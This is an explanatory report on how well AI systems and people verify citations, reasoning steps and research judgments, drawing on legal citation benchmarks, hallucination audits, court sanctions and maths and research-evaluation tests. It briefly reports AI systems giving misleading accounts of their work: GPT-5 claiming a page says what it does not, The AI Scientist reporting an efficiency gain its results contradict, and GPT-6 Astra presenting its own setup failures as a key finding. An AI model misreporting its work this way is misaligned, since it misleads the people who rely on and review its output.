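*Who Checks the Citations?* describes LePhantomCite, a test that researchers at Princeton University built to measure how well AI systems check citations. The test contains 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, worked as an agent that could take up to thirty steps per text. It could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

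| Error | How the researchers made it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Invented a reporter, volume and page | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% |
| The quotation is inexact | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95.2% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | Altered the claim, or used a model's false statement | 83.2% |
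| The page is wrong | Changed the page within the same case | 52.8% |

In an earlier summary of the results, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put the figure for wrong pages at only 18.2%. They blamed a lack of access, because free databases often leave out official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw, a commercial database, would not have this problem.

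Lack of access to sources cannot fully explain why models miss citation errors. Verma gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page, so they had nothing to look up. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, they caught 93 to 100% of the errors. When he kept the right case but changed the page, they caught 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% of those in briefs.

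In one miss, a citation quoted a rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. The quotation came from page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos, and Verma changed the page number to 371, where the court describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule, which it does not. In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses of this kind, its explanation relied on words that were not on the page. A reviewer who read only the explanation would find it convincing.

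The models did better when they could compare a claim with a whole opinion. The best model Demir and Canbaz tested classified 97% of claims correctly. But across all seven models, 15.4% of claims that the opinion never addressed were classified as supported, compared with 4.3% of claims that it contradicted. The models also had some trouble distinguishing what the court held from what a dissenting judge wrote.

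A checker that catches most errors can still be a nuisance if it rejects good citations. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in LePhantomCite contained a real error. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, raised fewer false alarms, and 76% of its flags were right. But it caught 63% of errors overall, compared with 84% for GPT-5, and almost none of the citations to the wrong page.

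When Verma told the models to confirm that the quoted words and the specific claim appear on the cited page, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations. A brief might have a hundred citations, five of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would catch three of the five errors and flag about twelve good citations under the ordinary instructions. Under the stricter ones, it would catch between three and four errors and flag about nineteen good citations. The lawyer would have more citations to read herself and would still miss one or two errors.

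Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models a hundred references from computer science papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5 scored 36%. The most accurate model scored 56%, but it rejected 94 of the 100 references.

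Part of the contrast with LePhantomCite comes from the scoring. The figures in the table above count only the errors that GPT-5 caught, while the GHOSTCITE score also counts the good references it accepted. GPT-5 recognised 28 of the 50 bad references but accepted only 8 of the 50 good ones. GHOSTCITE's bad references were also harder to spot, because they had already got past the writers and reviewers of published papers. LePhantomCite's nonexistent cases came from reporters that do not exist, so any competent search exposes them. The LePhantomCite agent could also search a legal database repeatedly and keep a record of what it had checked, whereas Xu and colleagues switched on web search but gave each model one prompt per reference. A firm choosing a checking tool should therefore ask how many good citations it rejects and where the errors in its test came from.

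### How often AI systems get citations wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known early audit of commercial legal research tools, which search a database before they answer. They found error rates of 17 to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vendors have since changed their products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. Their distinction between correct answers and grounded ones, whose citations support them, remains more useful, because later audits that measure only one can make a system look much safer than it is.

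Audits can most easily measure whether a source exists. The Princeton team asked eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT model to draft the same 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share was 1.2% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 but 6.6% for GPT-5.1, a later model. The team counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or did not match its reference. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document took longer to check.

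The share of false citations varies even more for scientific references. When Xu and colleagues asked thirteen models for references in forty areas of computer science, the share of false ones ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent. The models were much less reliable on recent work. Of the references they dated to 2000, 28% were false, compared with 99% of those they dated to 2025.

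Invalid references are far rarer in published papers. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 conference papers through a program that looked for matching titles. Sixteen research assistants then spent a month checking the 2,530 references it flagged and found that more than half were valid. About 1.1% of papers had at least one invalid reference, and the share rose from an average of 0.9% in 2020–2024 to 1.6% in 2025. Some of these errors predate chatbots, and a few spread by copying, including one that appeared in sixteen papers. In a survey by the same team, 41.5% of researchers admitted pasting in reference data without checking it.

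Letting a model reason for longer somewhat increases the share of its references that can be verified. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest twenty references for each of 1,000 published papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, without search tools. The share of references that matched a record in a bibliographic database rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, or about one more per list. The share without even a possible match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Some unmatched references may exist, because the databases are incomplete, and a matching reference may still be irrelevant to the paper. At high effort, the model's summaries of its reasoning also contained many more mentions of checking. But among lists produced at the same effort, those with more mentions of checking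 in their summaries did not consistently contain more real references.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems and found that between 5 and 18% did not work. They looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had never saved a page at that address, they concluded that the page had probably never existed. Such links made up 3 to 13% of all links, depending on the system, though the method also counts real pages that the archive missed.

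Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. The difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so how a system is built seems to matter more than how many steps it takes.

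Dead links are also easy to fix, though a working link shows only that a page exists. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The program could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write research reports, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims with factual support ranged from 39 to 77%.

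They then varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page on topic | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Opus 4.6: page on topic | Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| 50 | 97% | 38% | 98% | 61% |
| 150 | 99% | 17% | 100% | 58% |

As the models searched more, factual support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A reader who clicked a few links in the longest GPT-5.4 report and glanced at the pages would probably be reassured, even though five in six of its cited claims lacked support.

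Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models get overloaded and mix up facts from different pages. Their scoring may explain some of the drop. If several sentences come before a citation, the program requires the source to support all of them. A model that had read more might write longer passages between citations, which would lower its score even if it used its sources just as carefully. An AI judge did the scoring, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and it counted uncertain claims as unsupported. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the gap between the models is more reliable because the same judge and rule applied to both.

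### Authorities that nobody cited

All of these audits start from citations already on the page. LePhantomCite's five error types do not include the omission of a controlling case, so a memo that never mentions *Pell*, the decision that voids Dana's clause, would get a perfect score.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what should be there. For a scientific paper, that list can be its own bibliography. Mobini and colleagues cite an earlier study that found limited overlap between the references a model suggested for a paper and those the paper actually cited. A missing scientific reference is often harmless because several papers may support the same point equally well, but a missing legal decision can reverse the answer, as *Pell* does. A legal version of the test could take questions that courts have already decided, list the precedents on which each decision depended, and count how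 many the AI finds. It would cover only questions that a judge had already researched, and its lists would omit any precedent the judge had missed.

### False citations in court

The number of known cases is growing quickly. The Princeton team counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. *Citation roulette* (2026), a guide to checking AI output, reports that a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had about 1,600 court decisions worldwide by June 2026 and was growing by five or six a day. The database also covers false quotations and misstated authority. *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026) reports that sanctions against American lawyers rose rapidly in 2025. In an April 2026 message quoted by the State of Oregon, the chief judge of Oregon's Court of Appeals described a "rapidly escalating number" of such filings from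 lawyers and people representing themselves.

Most attention has gone to invented cases, but judges also object to briefs that misdescribe real ones. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reproduces a ruling about a brief that cited real decisions but explained them inaccurately. The judge wrote that it was "of no help" to the plaintiffs that they had not made up any cases.

In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent dispute in Kansas, the briefs attributed invented quotations to real decisions. Bar and Bench reports that they also cited a page of one case on whether to admit an expert's testimony, a subject the page did not discuss. The lawyer who wrote most of the briefs had used ChatGPT as a shortcut during a family medical emergency. He took primary responsibility, but the court also held the other lawyers who had signed responsible. In June 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee sanctioned a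 law firm whose filings cited authorities that did not support its arguments and quotations that did not exist, according to the National Law Review. The firm was suing another law firm for malpractice.

These were flagrant errors. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a case in which the judge stressed that the differences between the brief and its sources were not nuanced, and called them fabricated holdings. Merely reading *Corbin* too broadly is different. In *Barteca v. Tacobarn* (2026), a federal court in Connecticut said that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not violate Rule 11, the federal rule on what a lawyer certifies by signing a filing. Judges punish claims that nobody who had read the case could make, but they allow for the room for interpretation that makes the last stage of source checking difficult.

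### What the person who signs must check

Courts and bar associations hold whoever signs a document responsible for checking it, whatever tool produced the draft. The law firm White & Case (2026) cites guidance from the American Bar Association (ABA) that lawyers must review AI output before submitting it, check its citations, and correct errors of fact and law. It also quotes a federal court's statement that lawyers must still check their sources and make "a reasonable inquiry into existing law". These duties go beyond checking the citations in the draft. Correcting an error of law may mean rejecting an inference from a genuine case, and inquiring into existing law could turn up *Pell*.

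Other rules require less. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* tells lawyers to pull the original of every cited case, check quotations against it, and record a supervisor's approval. A lawyer could do all of this for Dana's memo and still miss both *Pell* and a bad inference about territory.

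The lawyer in *Barteca* only partly checked the citations he got from AI. He wrote his brief himself and then asked several AI tools for more arguments and cases. Worried about invented cases, he looked up every case in Lexis to confirm that it existed and that he had cited it correctly. But he did not adequately check the page numbers or quotations, and some of the quotations were false. The court said that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite. It fined him $3,500 and referred him to a grievance committee, although his candour counted in his favour.

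Judges disagree about how much citation-checking a lawyer can leave to software. In *Smith v. Polk* (2026), a federal court's standing order in North Carolina required a lawyer, or a paralegal under a lawyer's direction, to verify citations. The plaintiff's lawyer had instead run her briefs through a LexisNexis program and corrected whatever looked "alarming", but fabricated quotations got through. The judge found her response inadequate but imposed no sanction because she had accepted responsibility. Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, recounts the case in the second part of an article on cite-checking. A federal appellate court in Chicago had been more encouraging in *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026, reminding lawyers that they can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis to check the citations and that this is easier now than ever.

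In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals said that having AI write a brief and then only checking its citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law". Berman (2026), in *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, discussed the passage alongside *Dec* that April. The court accepted that cite-checking is an important part of producing a reliable brief, but added that it does not require a law degree. That is true of finding a case and comparing a quotation, but less true of deciding whether the case supports the claim.

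*Williams* does not establish that a lawyer can be punished for failing to think through a brief whose citations are all sound. The court did not have to decide that question. It ordered the appellant's lawyers to pay $8,044.25 towards the other side's legal fees because, according to a notice from the Oregon courts, their brief had included fabricated authority. The passage is better read as a warning about competence. The other rulings described here also depended on something false about a source, and under *Barteca*'s reading of Rule 11, a weak argument from real cases would probably bring no sanction.

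The duty to disclose missing cases is also narrow. Rule 3.3 of the ABA's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to disclose a controlling decision that the other side has not cited only if she *knows* it is directly against her client. A lawyer who relied on the AI and never heard of *Pell* would not break that rule, although she might have breached her separate duty of competence.

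Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. The ABA Journal describes a Minneapolis case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which a lawyer had not noticed that the cases his opponent cited did not exist. The judge did not sanction him but found this troubling, because answering an argument includes a basic check of the cases behind it.

### Why invented cases dominate the record

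An invented case is the easiest citation error to prove. Anyone with a database can show that *Taylor v. Hott* does not exist, and nobody can defend it as a matter of interpretation. To prove that a real case does not support a claim, someone has to read the case and explain why. Invented cases are therefore overrepresented among known errors.

The effect could be large. Suppose that a set of filings contains 100 invented cases and 300 real cases cited for things they do not say, and that courts notice 80% of the invented ones but only 10% of the others. Courts will then have found 80 invented cases and 30 misused ones, so invented cases will make up 73% of the known errors but only 25% of the actual ones. These figures are hypothetical because nobody knows the real detection rates. The case that Klemchuk describes shows how one kind of error can lead to the discovery of the other. After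 the defence admitted a single false citation, the plaintiffs examined the rest of the brief and found fourteen places where the cited cases did not stand for what it claimed. Without the false citation, those fourteen errors might have gone unnoticed.

There is also some evidence that models misdescribe cases much more often than they invent them. The 300 model-written statements in LePhantomCite came from an older experiment in which models were given only a case's citation and had to state what the case decided. When the Princeton team compared the statements with the decisions on Westlaw, only 42 were right. Those models were older and could not look anything up, so the rate is weak evidence about current tools. But every case was real, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught any of the 258 false statements.

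Penalties can make the imbalance worse. Oregon's Court of Appeals sets fines of $500 to $1,000 for each invented citation. It applied them in March 2026, fining a lawyer $10,000 for a brief with fifteen invented citations, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. Fining lawyers for each invented case gives them a good reason to buy software that finds such cases, but much less reason to read the real ones. If the software works, sanctions could fall even as lawyers misuse real cases as often as before, or more often.

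The growing number of court decisions also doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The count would rise if more lawyers used AI, if the tools got worse, or if judges began to look more carefully. Some of the errors would have happened without AI. *Hallucination or Old-Fashioned Error?* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal judge in Ohio who described the worry about AI as part of a larger concern that lawyers fail to cite their sources properly.

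Audits avoid some of these problems because the researchers planted most of the errors and know where they are. But they usually plant them one at a time and at a much higher rate than errors occur in ordinary briefs. Experienced lawyers could produce better figures for misused and missing authorities by taking a random sample of real AI-assisted memos, reading every cited case and researching each question from scratch. This would be expensive because it means doing much of the work twice. The lawyers could also record where a memo draws the wrong conclusion from a sound case it cites, an error that neither citation audits nor sanctions are set up to count.

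## Tests that look for errors in the reasoning steps

A citation audit would miss the error in the version of Dana's memo in which she sold in only one of the clause's three counties. To find it, a reviewer has to split the memo into steps, list what each step relies on, and judge whether the step follows from that. Most research on how well people and AI models do this uses mathematics, where experts can usually agree on which step went wrong.

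### Finding the first error

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that language models had written to maths problems, from schoolwork to Olympiad questions. The person or model taking the test must name the first step that contains an error, or conclude that every step is correct. One problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 such that cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution to check includes these steps:

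| Step | What it relies on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cosine repeats every 360° | A standard fact | Yes |
| 2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Step 1 | Yes |
| 3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | Step 2 and a supposed symmetry of cosine | No, the symmetry is false |
| 4. cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Step 3 and the rule that cos(−θ) = cos θ | Yes, but step 3 is wrong |

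The true symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives 152. The false one gives 28, whose cosine has the opposite sign.

Step 4 applies valid algebra to a false premise, so experts could disagree about whether to mark it wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this disagreement by asking only for the first error. That works for a chain of calculations but less well for a legal memo, which has branches. Claims 7 and 8 of Dana's memo concern how long the clause lasts, claim 9 concerns its territory, and all three feed into claim 10. A reviewer who stopped at a mistake in claim 7 would miss any mistake in claim 9, so a reviewer needs to look for the first error on each branch.

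The test's scoring penalises checkers that flag everything as well as those that flag nothing. It takes the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones and combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. A checker that locates 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores

2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72.

One that approves every solution scores zero.

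The best checker in the original comparison was OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed to reason at length before answering. Zheng and colleagues also prompted ordinary language models to criticise each step, and these did better than most *process reward models*, which are models trained specifically to score the steps of a solution. The process reward models did especially badly on problems harder than the ones they had trained on. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same test and finds that labels on individual steps matter a great deal. In its comparison, the strongest checker had trained on a very large number of these labels, and one trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. Neither paper is much of a guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can catch, because o1-mini dates from 2024 and AI has since solved some of the most famous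 open problems in mathematics.

The finding that human experts struggled is less likely to go out of date. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and only had to check solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference answers. Up to five experts then checked each solution, and the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three experts all agreed only 48% of the time. Checking a chain of reasoning seems to take much of the skill needed to produce it, unlike confirming that a case exists.

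### Right answers from faulty steps

Zheng and colleagues also counted how many solutions with right answers contained at least one faulty step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for a set of competition problems called MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. If a model got 60% of the Omni-MATH problems right, and half of those solutions had a faulty step, only about 30% of all its solutions would be sound throughout, which is half the success rate measured with an answer key.

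The 51.8% figure probably includes some solutions that were incomplete but not wrong. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error, along with false statements and invalid deductions, and Olympiad problems demand a lot of justification. The models that wrote the solutions are also old. But the share rose with difficulty for every model tested, and no model stood out as much worse than the others, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one bad system.

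There is little comparable evidence for law or medicine. *PLawBench* scores a legal answer's reasoning separately from its conclusion, which is the right design for measuring reasoning errors. But measuring them also requires experts to agree about both the reasoning and the conclusion, and legal experts often disagree about both.

### Sound data and a wrong conclusion

In the opposite failure, the evidence is accurate but the reasoning from it is wrong. Rasheed and colleagues describe an example from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system tried to make neural network training more efficient by reducing computation without losing accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. Its paper still reported improved training efficiency and gave the higher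 accuracy as the main evidence.

The accuracy figures were real and matched the experiment's output, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake. To see it, a reader would have had to remember what the experiment was for. The system's own AI reviewer missed it too. According to Rasheed and colleagues, such reviewers check whether a paper is internally consistent, not whether it measured the right thing. The human evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out what had happened, almost as much effort as doing the research.

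A much newer model made a similar mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, asked several models to do tasks from its own work, including a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

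These are single cases, so they don't show how common such errors are. A system for answering questions about company accounts allows a rough estimate, because it is partly meant to rule out bad sources and bad arithmetic.

### Checking figures automatically

Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, built this system at the Royal Bank of Canada on a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini. They gave it 1,000 questions that each required at least two calculations with figures from a financial report. The system plans its searches, retrieves passages and drafts an answer that shows its calculation. A checking program that cannot see the correct answer then tests the draft. It checks whether the cited passage exists, whether the figures come from it, and whether the calculation produces the stated answer. It also checks the units, the company and the period. The system accepts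 the first draft that passes, and on larger budgets it can try to repair one that fails.

With the largest budgets, the system got about 44% of the questions right, compared with about 40% for the same model answering in a single attempt without a checker. Checking helped only when the budget was large enough. With 1,000 tokens (the small chunks of text developers use to measure a model's use), the model alone got 18% right, while the system with the checker got almost none right because planning used up the budget before it could write an answer.

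An improvement of four percentage points is modest for a checker that tests so much, perhaps because many wrong answers passed its checks. In the paper's runs on larger budgets, the system wrote an average of 1.4 drafts per question, so it must have stopped after one draft at least 60% of the time. Only 44% of all answers were right, so if the system usually stopped because the draft had passed, at least one answer in six passed every check and was still wrong. This estimate is rough because some runs may have ended for other reasons, and strict scoring may have rejected a few acceptable answers.

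An answer can pass and still be wrong. Suppose a question asks how much a company's operating profit grew *excluding* a one-off sale of land, and the model uses the ordinary operating profit for both years. The figures come from the right company, report and years, and the subtraction is correct, but the result includes the land sale that the question excluded.

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles, using the data and code that the original researchers had deposited with the journals. The model flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). A flag may mean only a trivial mismatch in an appendix, so this is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. The workflow also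 tests how sensitive the results are to changes in the analysis. If a small and reasonable change makes a result disappear, the conclusion was weaker than it looked, even if every number in the article was correct.

### Recording what each claim rests on

For research reports in prose, which may have no calculations to rerun, Rasheed and colleagues propose *claim-level auditability*, which requires an AI agent to record how each claim depends on its evidence. The record is a graph of source passages, inferences, and the claims in the final report. Labelled links show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each supporting link has a score for the strength of that support.

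They propose four measures of such a record:

- **coverage**, the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources;
- **soundness**, the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim;
- **contradiction transparency**, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses; and
- **audit effort**, the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The example is a report on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. It has four sources and three claims, one of which is that models with search are preferable for *all* factual tasks. In the version without recorded reasoning, a reader can trace only one of the three claims, only one of the four citations supports its claim, and two contradictions are not disclosed. The version with recorded inferences gets full marks for coverage, soundness and transparency.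 The example shows how the measures work, but it is not evidence that an agent would meet them in practice.

A graph like this would help with the territory error in Dana's memo. *Harlan* sets conditions for enforcing a non-compete, and each condition needs support. If the only support for the territory being reasonable comes from *Corbin*, which concerned length, a reviewer can see the gap without rereading the whole memo. She would still not find *Pell*, because the graph leaves out cases the AI never retrieved.

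The soundness measure compares each claim with one cited source at a time, so it can miss support that comes from several sources combined. Claim 10 follows only from *Harlan*, the contract and Dana's job together, so a strict scorer would mark its citations as unsupported. Justice Stevens similarly criticized a judge in *Joiner* for considering the studies one at a time. None of the four measures directly tests whether an inference is valid. The graph stores the inferences, but a reviewer still has to judge them and trust that the AI wrote down the ones it actually used.

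Critics say that such graphs are too burdensome to maintain, that ordinary activity logs are enough, or that better models will make the graphs unnecessary. Rasheed and colleagues answer that a log shows which code ran but not why the system mistook higher accuracy for efficiency. They also argue that a reader needs to know what supports a claim even when the claim is correct. The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on how often models make mistakes.

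### When a computer checks every inference

Mathematicians can have a computer check their reasoning. They write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The program therefore rejects proofs with gaps that a human reader might fill in without noticing.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Whether solutions to the equations can break down is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays an account of the result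 by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

People need to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant, but nobody needs to look for a faulty step in this proof. If the statement allowed any force, for instance, the theorem would be worthless, since an infinitely strong push would obviously produce infinite speed. A reader therefore has to confirm that the statement requires the force and the initial flow to be smooth, and that it defines a solution in the usual way. She has to understand fluid equations to do this, but she doesn't have to follow the proof.

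She also has to ask whether the theorem answers her question. Proving that a fluid can break down under a smooth force is enough to solve the prize problem. Someone who wants to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force needs a different theorem. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of that theorem in November, according to an account the mathematician Terence Tao gave at the time. The remaining risk is like the one in *Lakeridge*, where the lower courts could apply a test correctly and still reach the wrong result if it was the wrong test.

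A proof checker could also test part of Dana's memo. A programmer could write the rule in *Harlan* as a formal statement that a clause is enforceable if it protects a legitimate interest, its length is reasonable and its territory is reasonable. The checker would then reject any argument for enforcement that proved only the first two conditions. But someone would have to enter "three counties is a reasonable territory" as a premise, and the checker would accept it. It would also accept a version of the rule that left out *Pell*. A lawyer has to find out what her axioms are and can't fix them in advance as a mathematician can.

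### How well AI judges research plans

Many expert judgments have no proof, such as whether a proposed research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this judgment about AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a model has to pick the one that a particular researcher preferred.

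The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%, based on how often the labels matched scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. For many pairs, no single other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, the scores matched the label 83% of the time.

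In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so these results are weak evidence that newer models have worse judgment. They do suggest that general improvements in AI have not carried over to this task.

Some of the models' weaknesses can be found without the experts' labels. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The proposals' merits had not changed, so at least one of the two answers was badly calibrated. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals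 answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is much closer to the human estimate.

Models also seem too generous. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve leading models whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, using labels derived from reviewers' comments. The summary of *SoundnessBench* reports a persistent bias towards optimism. An AI reviewer with that bias would be most dangerous as a first filter, because the proposals it wrongly approves go on to use up time and money.

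### Grading whole tasks by hand

Epoch AI's tests come closer to ordinary expert work. Its staff gave six models eleven tasks of the kind they do themselves, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

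In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that uses the same model as author and reviewer.

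A score of 82% can overstate how much of the work is usable. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising directions, and fail the harder ones, such as designing an experiment that someone could carry out. A single failure can also spoil everything that depends on it. Even if GPT-6 Astra's pilot had clear charts, accurate numbers and a well-organised write-up, its main finding would still have been an artefact of the pilot's settings. Hand grading can catch this because the graders know what a good pilot looks like, but the need for graders with that knowledge makes it slow and expensive.

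### What experts' labels can establish

Tests like *TASTE* treat an expert's opinion as the right answer, but the experts often disagreed. Before discussing the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The 77% figure applies only after discussion, and only to pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident and saw a large difference in quality. The models' scores therefore describe the clearest cases, and ordinary pairs may have no agreed answer.

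Even in the clearest cases, disagreement limits what a score can mean. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two experts each pick it with the same probability, independently of each other. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77.

A perfect judge would then score only 87% against one expert's labels, and a model that scored 60% against those labels would be right about 64% of the time. By the same calculation, experts who agree 53% of the time are each right about 62% of the time.

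The assumption of independence favors the experts. If most of them share a mistaken belief about which techniques work, they will agree with one another, and a model that correctly disagrees will lose marks. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring judgments about research against experimental results instead of experts' opinions. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human experts on that test. The two tests measure different things, so the results do not contradict each other, but a low score on *TASTE* does not prove poor research judgment in general.

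Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of their disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time might have resolved many of these disagreements. A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

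Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. An experiment could settle those, though perhaps not for years. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed a project's importance, novelty and chances of success differently. In these cases, neither researcher had made an error that more time or data would reveal. The label records what one expert values, and a model that matches it has predicted a preference, which can be useful to someone who shares the expert's priorities but cannot show that the model's reasoning was correct.

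## Whether the reasoning an AI shows is the reasoning behind its answer

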